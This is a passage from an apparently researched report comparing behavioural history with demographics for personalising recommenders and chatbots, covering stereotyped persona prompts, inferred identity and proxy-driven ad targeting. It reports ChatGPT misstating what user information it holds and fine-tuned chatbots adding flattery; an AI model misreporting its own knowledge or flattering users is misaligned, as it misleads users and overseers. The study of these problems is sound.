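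The researchers counted the visits on which the shelf price happened to match the price a model would have offered that household, so they did not need to send out coupons. Fewer than one visit in five had a discount, so they gave visits with a discount more weight.

Charging everyone full price earned an average of 5.50 cents per customer, and giving everyone the discount earned 6.45 cents. The table shows the profit from discounts targeted by seven machine-learning methods. The demographics include income, family size and employment, and the history includes how often the household bought on discount.

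| Method | Demographics only | History only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso regression | 6.53 | 7.28 | 7.27 |
| Elastic net regression | 6.57 | 7.28 | 7.27 |
| Neural network | 6.35 | 7.53 | 7.41 |
| Deep neural network | 6.47 | 7.18 | 7.26 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6.00 | 7.12 | 7.07 |
| Random forest | 5.60 | 7.11 | 6.33 |
| XGBoost | 5.50 | 7.07 | 7.17 |

With demographics alone, four of the seven methods did worse than giving everyone the discount, and the other three beat it by at most 0.12 cents. With history alone, all seven beat it by at least 0.62 cents. Adding demographics to history made little difference, except with the random forest, which did much worse. The standard errors are mostly around 0.4 cents, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but every method did better with history alone than with demographics alone.

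A model similar to the one from 1996, which combined purchase histories with basic demographics, earned 7.53 cents, or 16.7% more than the blanket discount. Its gain over charging full price was 2.1 times the blanket discount's gain, not far from the 2.5 times that Rossi and colleagues estimated.

In one case, demographics alone did almost as well as demographics and history together. Households bought no mayonnaise on 96% of their shopping trips, so the researchers also trained the methods on data adjusted to contain more purchases. The neural network then earned 7.00 cents with demographics alone and 7.13 cents with history added. The other six methods earned between 5.56 and 6.54 cents with demographics alone, so the neural network's result may have been luck.

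Smith and colleagues also scored each model by the average probability it gave to what households actually did. Across all the models, this score had almost no correlation with profit (−0.08). A random forest with only basic demographics had the highest score, 0.941, but its discounts earned 5.24 cents, less than offering no discounts. A model can score well by predicting that nobody will buy mayonnaise, which doesn't help a company decide who should get a coupon.

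### Adding age and gender to film and music histories

Recommending films is closer to predicting chatbot preferences than targeting coupons is, because the system has to predict taste rather than sensitivity to price. In *Gender In Gender Out*, Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) trained a recommender on people's histories, then added one demographic attribute at a time. They used two datasets from MovieLens, a film-rating website, and one from the music service Last.fm. They trained on the oldest 80% of each person's history and tested on the newest 10%.

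The table shows nDCG scores, which are higher when items the person went on to choose appear near the top of the list.

| Attribute added to history | MovieLens (845 users) | MovieLens (5,755 users) | Last.fm (836 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 | 0.074 | 0.199 |
| Gender | 0.104 | 0.073 | 0.208 |
| Age | 0.100 | 0.072 | – |
| Occupation | 0.098 | 0.072 | – |
| US state | 0.102 | 0.077 | – |
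| Continent | – | – | 0.202 |
| EU or elsewhere | – | – | 0.210 |

Every attribute raised the score in the smaller film dataset, gender by 17%, but gender, age and occupation all lowered it slightly in the larger one. If gender added much information about taste in films beyond what people had already watched, it should have raised the score in both.

Part of the gain in the smaller dataset may come from the extra flexibility that any added input gives a model. Four very different attributes each improved the score by 10% to 17%, which would be surprising if the gains came from information about users' taste. Shuffling the attributes among users, as Orlikowski and colleagues did in a study of toxicity ratings, would have tested this.

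Adding gender also narrowed the range of recommendations. The number of different films recommended fell from 970 to 825 in the smaller dataset and from 1,988 to 1,703 in the larger one. On Last.fm, the number of artists fell from 4,508 to 3,866. Attributes with many categories, such as state, did not always have this effect.

Demographics may add little partly because people's viewing or listening history already reveals some of them. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) cites earlier work that inferred people's gender from their film ratings with close to 80% accuracy. Slokom and colleagues also included only people with at least 20 films or artists in their history, so their results don't apply to new users, for whom demographics should help most.

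### How soon history overtakes demographics

The number of ratings it takes for history to overtake demographics depends on how strongly demographics predict taste and how noisy the ratings are. A simple statistical model shows how. Suppose people's lasting tastes vary with a variance of V, and each rating equals the person's taste plus random noise with a variance of N. Both follow a bell curve. If demographics explain a share R² of the differences in taste, the remaining variance is:

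- V × (1 − R²) after using demographics
- V ÷ (1 + nV/N) after using n ratings

History is the better predictor once the number of ratings, n, exceeds (N/V) × R² ÷ (1 − R²). The table gives the smallest whole number of ratings that meets this condition.

| Share of lasting taste that demographics explain | Noise variance 4 times taste variance | Noise variance 20 times taste variance |
|---|---|---|
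| 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 25% | 2 | 7 |
| 50% | 5 | 21 |

The first column refers to lasting taste, not to single ratings, which also contain noise. If the noise variance is four times the taste variance, demographics that explain 4% of the variance in single ratings explain 20% of the variance in lasting taste.

This helps explain why, in Sorensen and colleagues' tests, one past rating predicted how a person would rate hate speech better than a long list of demographic facts did, but four earlier answers predicted a person's opinions no better than ideology did.

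A system can combine both sources, starting with the group's average and gradually giving the person's own ratings more weight as they accumulate. If the noise variance is four times the variance in taste within the group, one rating gets 20% of the weight, four get 50% and 16 get 80%. The best coupon model in the mayonnaise study works in much the same way. For households with few purchases, it relies mainly on what similar households do.

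*Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm* (2025) describes a way to determine how much history a real system needs. The researchers keep the test data fixed, cut people's histories to different lengths, and measure how well standard recommenders perform at each length. Adding a recommender that uses only demographics would show how much history the others need to outperform it.

A longer history isn't always better for language models. In *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of simulated users, accuracy at recognising a person's real choices was about 54% with 10 past items, 64% with 15 and 59% with 25.

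### Netflix and the sign-up questionnaire

Netflix states that its recommendation system "does not include demographic information (such as age or gender)" in its decisions. It draws on people's viewing and ratings, the behaviour of members with similar tastes, and information about each title. It also uses the time of day, preferred languages, devices and how long people watched.

Netflix took a similar position when it expanded to 130 more countries in 2016. It used one algorithm worldwide and treated demographics as almost irrelevant, according to *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are ‘Garbage’ for Predicting Taste* (Morris, 2016). It had previously run separate copies of its algorithms in different regions because film licences, and therefore catalogues, differed between countries, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System*. They were working at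 Netflix on a single system that would share data across countries, mainly to improve recommendations in the smaller ones.

Netflix's choice to leave out age and gender is evidence that a large company can do without them, but it doesn't show how much they would add. Some of Netflix's other inputs, such as language, are also related to where people come from. People can still feel that a system has guessed their group when it doesn't use demographics, as shown by a 2018 complaint, reported by AARP, about Netflix's artwork.

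To deal with cold start, Netflix asks new members to pick a few titles they like. Members who skip this step get a varied set of popular titles. Once members start watching, their viewing replaces these first choices, and recent viewing counts for more than older viewing.

Collaborative filtering treats each title a new member picks like a first rating. Three picks can therefore predict taste better than age and gender if demographics explain only a small part of it. But picks are stated preferences, and people may choose films they admire rather than ones they will watch.

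Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that, even with the questionnaire, recommendations were satisfactory for members with a long history but not for new ones. *Cold-start Problems in Recommendation Systems via Contextual-bandit Algorithms*, a 2014 paper on new users, points out that answering even five questions takes effort. It describes using demographics, usually age, occupation and gender, as another common way to handle new users.

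Netflix found that its main ranking algorithm worked better, even for established members, when it combined personal signals with a good deal of general popularity. This resembles the chatbot results, where pooled preferences accounted for most of the improvement.

### Recommenders that use language models

A language model can recommend items to someone with no purchase or viewing history, because its training data includes a lot about films, books and the people who tend to like them. This could make demographics more useful than they are in collaborative filtering, but it could also lead to stereotyped recommendations.

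The clearest recent comparison is about places rather than products. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested how well a language model predicts where a person will go next. Accuracy rose steadily as the model received more days of the person's movements, while age, gender, occupation and income added little.

The researchers checked several possible reasons why the attributes helped the language model so little. The model did use the attributes, because they changed its rankings, and giving it the wrong ones made it less accurate. The attributes were no more useful when the researchers removed the person's record of past stays, so the history was not making them redundant. A conventionally trained model also gained little from them, so the language model was not simply bad at using them.

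A model can therefore respond strongly to demographics without performing better because of them. If the researchers had compared only correct and incorrect attributes, demographics would have looked useful, but the comparison with no attributes showed otherwise. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) examines whether adding one demographic sentence to a prompt moves recommendations towards items typical of that group. Such a shift would show that the sentence affects the model, but not that the person wants those items.

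Behavioural history is especially useful for predicting where people will go, because they often return to the same places. But someone choosing a film usually wants one they haven't seen.

Basic attributes did better in *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* (2025), which tested how well a model chooses and uses online tools for a particular user. With basic attributes but no behavioural history, the model scored about 0.25 out of 1. With neither, it scored 0.07. Basic attributes helped overall, but without history the model did poorly at choosing the tools a user preferred. The users were synthetic, so the links between their attributes and behaviour were produced when the data was generated, and real people may not follow the same patterns.

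Requests to a language model can also mix demographics with preferences. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Next-Generation Recommender Systems*, created about 30,000 test requests for films and books. One of their "demographics-based" examples comes from a philosophy professor who wants films with complex themes and moral dilemmas. The model could find a suitable film from those preferences without knowing the person's job.

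The test has 7,365 film requests based on interests but only 279 based on demographics, and no book requests based on demographics. This is partly because few public datasets contain both kinds of information. Huang and colleagues had to use an older MovieLens dataset with one million ratings because the later versions, with 10 and 20 million ratings, do not include users' demographics.

### How far the results apply to chatbots

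Collaborative filtering depends on many people rating the same items. A popular film may have thousands of ratings, but chatbot users write their own prompts and get replies that nobody else has seen. Even in PRISM, several people rarely rated the same reply. So a chatbot can't learn a reply's factors from other people's ratings of it.

A recommender for AI replies can describe them by features they share, such as length, tone or use of tables, and learn how much each person likes those features. Fradkin and colleagues did this with votes from Arena. The individual chatbot in PRISM-X also resembles collaborative filtering, because its user embeddings are built from components that all users share. It had only a very small advantage over the pooled chatbot, so the gains seen with films or groceries may not carry over to AI.

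Recommenders also get more feedback. Netflix once relied on star ratings, but streaming lets it record what people play, when they stop and which recommendations they ignore. Chatbot companies have full conversations, but these are harder to interpret. A follow-up question could mean that the reply was interesting or unclear, and a user who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. Explicit ratings would help, but Scientific American notes that people don't reliably provide them even for films and products.

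In some conversations, the user has no settled preference to predict. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference or ask for help. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

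The researchers then built simulated shoppers who learn what they want during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received complete preferences at the start. When it had up to five turns to help shoppers work out what they wanted, they ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books. When people don't yet know what they want, explaining the options may help more than demographics or history, though real shoppers may learn differently from simulated ones.

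Another weakness of viewing and purchase records is that people don't always endorse what they choose. A columnist in the New Statesman describes saving worthwhile documentaries and subtitled dramas to watch later, then watching the reality shows and true crime that Netflix suggests. A system that learns from her viewing will predict it well but recommend fewer of the programmes she wishes she watched. The extra flattery from the fine-tuned chatbots in PRISM-X is a similar problem.

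The records also partly reflect what the system recommended. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe a feedback loop in which popular videos get more recommendations and therefore more views. They add that household members often share one profile, so a parent's recommendations may depend on what a child watched. Shared use could cause similar problems for a chatbot that remembers past conversations.

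## Demographic steering: when a model is told or guesses a user's group

Demographic steering means changing a model's output based on the user's group. The user may state the group, a developer may put it in the model's instructions, or the model may infer it from a name, a dialect or a topic. A recommender system can leave out age and gender, as Netflix's does, but this is harder for a chatbot because group membership can come up in any conversation.

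A user who mentions being Nigerian while asking about visas may not want that to affect later advice about films. If a developer tells the model the user's group, the user may not know and so may be unable to correct a mistake. If the model guesses the group, it may guess wrong without the user or the developer noticing.

### Models speaking for a group

In PRISM-X, people did not like a chatbot with demographics in its prompt more than a generic one. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examined how such prompts affect the content of answers. It compared 3,200 people in the US with four language models from 2023, including GPT-4, across 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. The models were told to "Speak from the perspective of [identity]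 living in America" and answered each question in free text 100 times per identity.

The researchers looked for three problems. The first, misportrayal, occurs when a model's answers are closer to how outsiders imagine a group than to what the group's members say. A likely cause is that people rarely state their own identity when they write online, so text containing the words "a blind person" was often written by someone who isn't blind. For example, when GPT-4 gave views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border.

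To measure misportrayal, the researchers collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them. For each of the model's answers, they used an embedding model to find the member's answer and the outsider's answer closest in meaning, then tested which tended to be closer. They also used five other measures, such as word overlap, which gave 24 comparisons per question across four models. The table shows how many of these comparisons had the model's answers significantly closer to the outsiders' answers, for the identities with the clearest problems.

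| Identity | What life is like in the US (24 comparisons) | Two political questions (48 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

The result for White people shows that misportrayal doesn't only affect minorities. The researchers suggest that White Americans seldom mention being White, so other people write much of the text that does. All six measures use the same answers, so the comparisons are not independent. They also show only which human answers were closer to the model's, and a model could be far from both. The researchers found no misportrayal in tasks such as rating whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers.

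### How an accurate average can hide disagreement

Flattening means portraying a group as more uniform than its members are. Language models learn to produce likely text, which favours common answers over unusual ones. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson measured how much the 100 answers for each identity differed in wording, in meaning and on a five-point scale. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale.

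A model can understate how much a group's members disagree and still get the group's average right. Suppose 40% of a group strongly oppose a policy (1 on a five-point scale), 20% are neutral (3) and 40% strongly support it (5). The table compares the group's answers with those of two models answering on its behalf.

| Who answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Variance | Chance of matching a random member |
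|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 3 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Model that always answers 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Model with more varied answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 3 | 0.5 | 10% |

One model portrays a deeply divided group as unanimously neutral, and the other gives mild opinions that nobody in the group holds, yet both would look perfect to a researcher who checked only averages. Even a model that reproduced the 40–20–40 split could not tell which side a particular user was on.

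Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, does not reliably make its answers as varied as people's. At the highest temperature the researchers tried with GPT-4, its answers became incoherent and were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures. The GPT-4.1 digital twins in the mega-study, which used a newer model, also varied less than the people they represented.

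Essentialising means treating identity as a fixed nature that determines how people think or behave. For example, when GPT-4 played a Black woman, some of its replies to a friend's post began with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis", while as a White man, it wrote "Hey buddy". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that demographic prompts essentialise by design, because they present identity as the reason people answer differently.

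The researchers tested whether developers who want a wide range of ideas, for example when trying out a new product, need demographic prompts. They compared the range of 99 answers from prompts based on demographics, personality types, political leaning, star signs or random personal details. For every model, at least one non-demographic prompt produced as wide a range as the demographic ones, or wider. Random personal details usually produced the widest range, though partly because models repeated those details in their answers. This shows that demographic prompts are often unnecessary for brainstorming, but the researchers did not directly measure essentialising or how much harm the prompts do.

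Developers could also give the user's group to the reward model they use to train a chatbot. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested three kinds of demographic prompt on seven openly available reward models. The prompts had very small effects on how well the models' scores matched the group's answers in OpinionQA, and most models did better without them. In a separate test of five of the models, the prompts made two more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely. The prompts may have done so little because reward models learn to score text, not to play a role. Training a reward model with demographic data could have a different result.

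### When users state their group

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that popular chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations both when users stated their race and when they only hinted at it. The chatbots' replies tended to hide the influence of race.

In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues repeated part of this test by adding sentences such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films. GPT-4o mini recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no men, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of men and no women. It recommended *Black Panther* to all Black users and 6% of White users.

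They then asked 400 people, half of them Black, to make the same request from their own ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to only one of them. The wording may explain much of the contrast, because "keep in mind" is close to an instruction to use the person's race. Such tests show what a model can do with a stated identity, but they can greatly exaggerate group differences in everyday use.

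A user's stated group can also affect a model's answers to tasks where the group is irrelevant. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examined how models answered programming problems for users with different demographic profiles. Greetings that reflected the profile appeared in 65.4% of responses, and text in the user's native language appeared in 32.5%. The models mentioned nationality in 30.2% of their reasoning but only 8.6% of their responses, so a user who read only the response would often miss these references. These figures do not show that anyone received worse code.

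### What a name changes

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) carried out an early large study of guessed identity at OpenAI, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took the opening messages of real chats and generated new replies as if the user had a different first name. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the differences between replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. To allow for chance, they subtracted cases in which the stereotype was reversed.

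Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies to randomly chosen English messages. They were most common in open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where the rate was over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and under 1% for the others. The researchers found no significant differences in reply quality by gender or race.

The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic people. The study changed only the name, not the message, so it could not detect effects of how different groups write or what they ask about. These models are also now old.

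### Guesses from conversation topics

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models guess a user's group from stereotyped interests. They built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asked for advice over six rounds. In some, the user mentioned only neutral things, such as bread, and in others, things people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup or beer.

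The researchers examined three small models from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families using probes, which are simple programs trained to identify the user's group from a model's internal activity. The probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian 7.4% of the time in neutral conversations and 98.8% of the time after stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

Asking the models directly about a user's group would not have revealed that they were relying on stereotypes. The models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it described Korean street food and K-pop.

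Models sometimes guessed a user's group wrongly even after the user had stated it. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe for Llama identified the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to questions where gender was relevant mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. A man who likes designing clothes might therefore get advice meant for women, even after saying he is a man.

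Probes can show that a model's internal activity contains information about a user's group, but not that the model uses it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared film recommendations after matched conversations with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age. Depending on the model, four to seven of the nine kinds of hint changed the recommendations significantly. Hints that the user was Black or a child affected all five models, while hints that the user was White affected none.

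Larger changes in a model's internal activity went with larger changes in its recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. But the experiment can't separate a guess about the user from a response to the topic. A model that recommends films about Black families after a user mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, may just be staying on topic.

A voice can also reveal age or gender, but models do not necessarily respond to these cues. *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, a 2026 study of models that accept spoken questions, measured how often answers suited the speaker's age group. Compared with written questions, the rate rose by 61.1 points for children and fell by 47.2 points for adults. The models seem to have given everyone more conversational answers, which suited children better, so they probably weren't recognising children.

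### Smaller effects in real conversations

Real users rarely mention six stereotyped interests in a row, so Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used real conversations from PRISM and another dataset. After each conversation, they had a model give advice on something unrelated, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor.

Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most different groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other areas, such gaps averaged between 0.75 and 2.5 percentage points. Individual conversations changed the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

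The table shows the average difference in the salary that Gemma recommended to two PRISM users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Belonging to different groups added at most $14 to the difference between people's recommended salaries, while discussing different topics added at least $173. But most of the difference remained between people of the same group who had discussed the same topic, so PRISM's 22 broad topics explain only part of it. Topics explained more in the other dataset, which sorts conversations into narrower topics. In that dataset, conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and those about tight budgets or looking for work led to lower ones.

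The models probably weren't guessing most users' groups. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to identify seven attributes from PRISM conversations, only its answers for gender and English proficiency were more accurate than always choosing the most common answer.

How a user reveals their group also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to compare explicit statements, names, dialect and earlier conversations as cues to a user's group. The table shows how often three models identified the user as Black when the prompt contained a cue associated with Black Americans.

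| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

When models guessed a user's race, the salaries they recommended differed between users guessed to be Black and users guessed to be White, by about $340 to $1,240 depending on the model. But a cue can affect answers without any such guess. OLMo never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet rewriting a request in African American English changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. OLMo may have responded only to differences in wording and grammar, which would still affect people who write that way.

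### The double bind

Ignoring identity can also serve people badly. In the study by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, 1,200 Black and White Americans each considered 20 of 60 possible requests to a chatbot. They wanted personalisation most for choosing dinner (66%) and least for two programming questions (21%). Many also wanted some answers to reflect their race or gender. For example, 36% of Black participants wanted a poem about identity and belonging to consider their race, and 56% of women wanted advice on a wedding outfit to consider their gender.

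Black participants worried more than White participants, and women more than men, about both stereotyped and generic answers. The researchers call this a double bind, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. A Black user who turns personalisation on risks being stereotyped, but turning it off means getting answers designed around other people.

The researchers compared these preferences with what 800 people received from their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When participants asked ChatGPT for five cuisines to try, 378 of 387 lists included Italian and Mexican food, and only four included Ethiopian. ChatGPT recommended a dating app aimed at queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users. It recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. The recommendations were mostly generic, and the tailored ones often went to the wrong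 people.

The researchers conclude that, for most of the other requests, chatbots personalised more than people wanted. That conclusion is less secure, because they counted any recommendation outside the five most common as personalised, and some of those may have been random variation between replies.

The double bind is also weaker if a system can learn a person's tastes another way. Someone who wants Ethiopian recipes can ask for them or rate a few dishes, without the chatbot assuming anything from their race. But new users have no ratings, and it is unfair if only some people have to explain themselves to get useful answers. All the groups were about equally willing to turn personalisation on, and participants named privacy as a drawback more often than stereotyping.

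### Why audits need group data

Researchers cannot check whether a chatbot treats groups differently unless they know, or can signal, who belongs to which group. Because Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had recorded participants' race and gender, they could see that a few differences in recommendations were significant, though most were not. Both chatbots gave men and women different haircut suggestions, a difference many people would want. Gemini also gave them different credit cards and neighbourhoods, and there was preliminary evidence that it showed men cards with slightly higher fees. US law restricts advertisers from targeting housing and credit by gender or race, but it is unclear how those rules apply to a chatbot's advice.

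Auditors can collect users' group data without giving it to the chatbot. In this study, participants reported their race and gender to the researchers and all asked the chatbot the same questions through their usual accounts.

An audit can still mislead if it uses only one cue to signal group membership. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model that Tonneau and colleagues tested for race, at least two cues gave significant results in opposite directions, so a model might appear to favour Black users with one cue and White users with another. An audit using a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The researchers recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately.

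### Can instructions reduce stereotyping?

The simplest remedy, telling a model to ignore the user's group, works poorly. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues told models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user, but this helped only with political questions. Yan and colleagues found that instructions to ignore demographics had little effect on film recommendations and sometimes moved them further towards the stereotype.

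If a developer needs a model to speak as a member of a group, giving it a name can work better than giving it a label. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that names common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, usually produced answers closer to what Black people said than the label "Black man" did. Names did not help as reliably for White men and women. As with temperature, using names reduced the problem but did not remove it.

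Training seems to reduce stereotyping more. In the tasks Eloundou and colleagues examined, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred replies.

Developers with access to a model's internal activity can also identify the pattern associated with a demographic hint and remove it while the model is writing. When Yan and colleagues removed the pattern for race in one Qwen model, the share of recommended films with racial associations fell by 9 to 13 percentage points. On a broader measure of how far recommendations moved, the method worked up to 9.2 times as well as an instruction. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 points.

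Removing one influence without disturbing another was harder. The intended stereotypes fell significantly in seven of 18 tests with two kinds of hint, and the other stereotypes stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. Some of the influence may also be worth keeping. If a user seems to be a child, removing the effect of age could lead a chatbot to recommend unsuitable films.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández pushed a model's internal activity towards the user's stated group, which largely corrected the effect of conflicting stereotypes. When users had not stated a group, the researchers pushed the activity towards "no information" instead, but answers generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

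Users cannot check for steering just by asking the chatbot what information it has about them. In the study by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, ChatGPT denied having the user's name in 39% of cases where the user had entered it in the settings. Where the user hadn't entered a name, it claimed to have one 24% of the time, and it was wrong in 15 of those 36 cases.

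## History as a stand-in for group membership, and whom it serves worse

A system that learns only from what people do can still treat demographic groups differently, because people in different groups often behave differently. A developer who leaves out age, gender and race to avoid demographic steering may therefore not fully avoid it, although relying on behaviour alone would improve predictions in many of the studies so far.

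### What Facebook Likes reveal

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, measured how well a simple record of behaviour, people's Facebook Likes, predicts their personal traits. They collected the profiles of 58,466 US volunteers and their Likes (the pages, brands and other content each person had endorsed), with a median of 68 Likes per person. They condensed each person's Likes into at most 100 numbers and used regression to predict traits from them, always testing the model on people outside its training data.

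The table shows how often the model could tell two people apart when one came from each group. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Groups | Correct |
|---|---|
| Black and White Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| People whose parents stayed together or separated | 60% |

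Telling which of two people belongs to a small group is much easier than finding the group's members in a whole population. Only 4.3% of the men had profiles that indicated they were gay. If the model's scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that catches 80% of gay men would also flag about 20% of straight men, and only about 15% of those flagged would be gay. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions, even when incorrect, could threaten someone's freedom or life.

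Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model mostly predicted sexual orientation from weaker signs, such as liking Britney Spears. Hiding likes of explicitly gay pages would therefore do little to keep a user's orientation private.

Other records reveal personal traits too. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes studies that inferred race and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people, and age and gender from the text of 71,000 blogs. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. These records explained 6% to 16% more of the variance in income than socio-demographic facts did alone.

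A few chats may reveal less, as Kimi K2.6's mostly poor guesses about PRISM users suggest, but a chatbot that keeps years of conversations has far more information to draw on.

### How a proxy preserves a group difference

A proxy is information that can stand in for other information because the two are correlated. Some proxies are obvious, such as the interests "Hijab Fashion" and "Hispanic Culture", which were once among Facebook's advertising categories, according to Tech Policy Press. Others are harder to spot because each reveals little by itself.

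Suppose a town has 500 people from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 70% follow a local radio station's page, compared with only 20% in group B. A landlord gives an advertising system a list of 100 tenants, 90 of them from A, and asks it to find similar people. The system has no data on anyone's group.

1. It compares the tenants with the rest of the town. Of the tenants, 65 follow the station (63 from A and two from B), compared with 45% of the town.
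2. Because following the station is more common among tenants, the system counts it as a sign of similarity and shows the ad to the station's followers.
3. Those followers include 350 people from A and 100 from B. Group A is half of the town but 78% of the ad's audience.

More data makes the proxy stronger. Suppose a sports club and a bakery have pages with the same pattern of followers as the radio station, and within each group, following one page is unrelated to following another. Then 92% of people who follow two of the pages are in group A, as are 98% of those who follow all three. If the developer removed the radio station from the data to fix the problem, 92% of people who follow the other two pages would still be in group A.

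A group difference can also persist because members of the groups want different things. In the first section's example of short and long answers, a system that knew everyone's type but nobody's group would give short answers to two thirds of A and one third of B. That seems fair, since each person gets the kind of answer they usually choose. The housing example is different because the tenant list reflects who rented from the landlord in the past, and people in B who never see the ad lose a chance to apply.

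### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool worked much like the system in the housing example. After a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook agreed in 2019 to provide a modified version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. The new tool ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, postcode and the profile field showing which gender a user was interested in. It could still use online behaviour, region, profession and field of study.

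Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made the audiences less skewed. They used both tools to build audiences from the same lists of people in public voter records. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the original tool were women, compared with 91.2% for the modified one. When it contained only men, the audiences were over 99% male with the original tool and over 95% male with the modified one. With lists of people aged 18 to 24, the average age of the audience was about 22 for both tools.

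Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an ad. The researchers therefore took a large list of Black voters and a similar list of White voters, and estimated what share of each list was in each audience.

| Audience built from | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Modified | 62.3% | 12.3% |
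| White voters | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Modified | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test, the modified tool was no less skewed than the original. Its audience based on Black voters included Black voters at about five times the rate of White voters, compared with about four times for the original. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, the modified tool was slightly less skewed. They could check only voters from North Carolina, so the racial make-up of most of each audience remained unknown.

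These lists were an extreme test, because their members may have had little in common apart from the trait the researchers chose. A more realistic test used a list of Facebook's own employees, as if the company were recruiting similar people. The job ad went to an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% for an audience based on random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second. Some of this skew could have come from profession and region, which the tool could still use, so the test doesn't show how much was due to behaviour.

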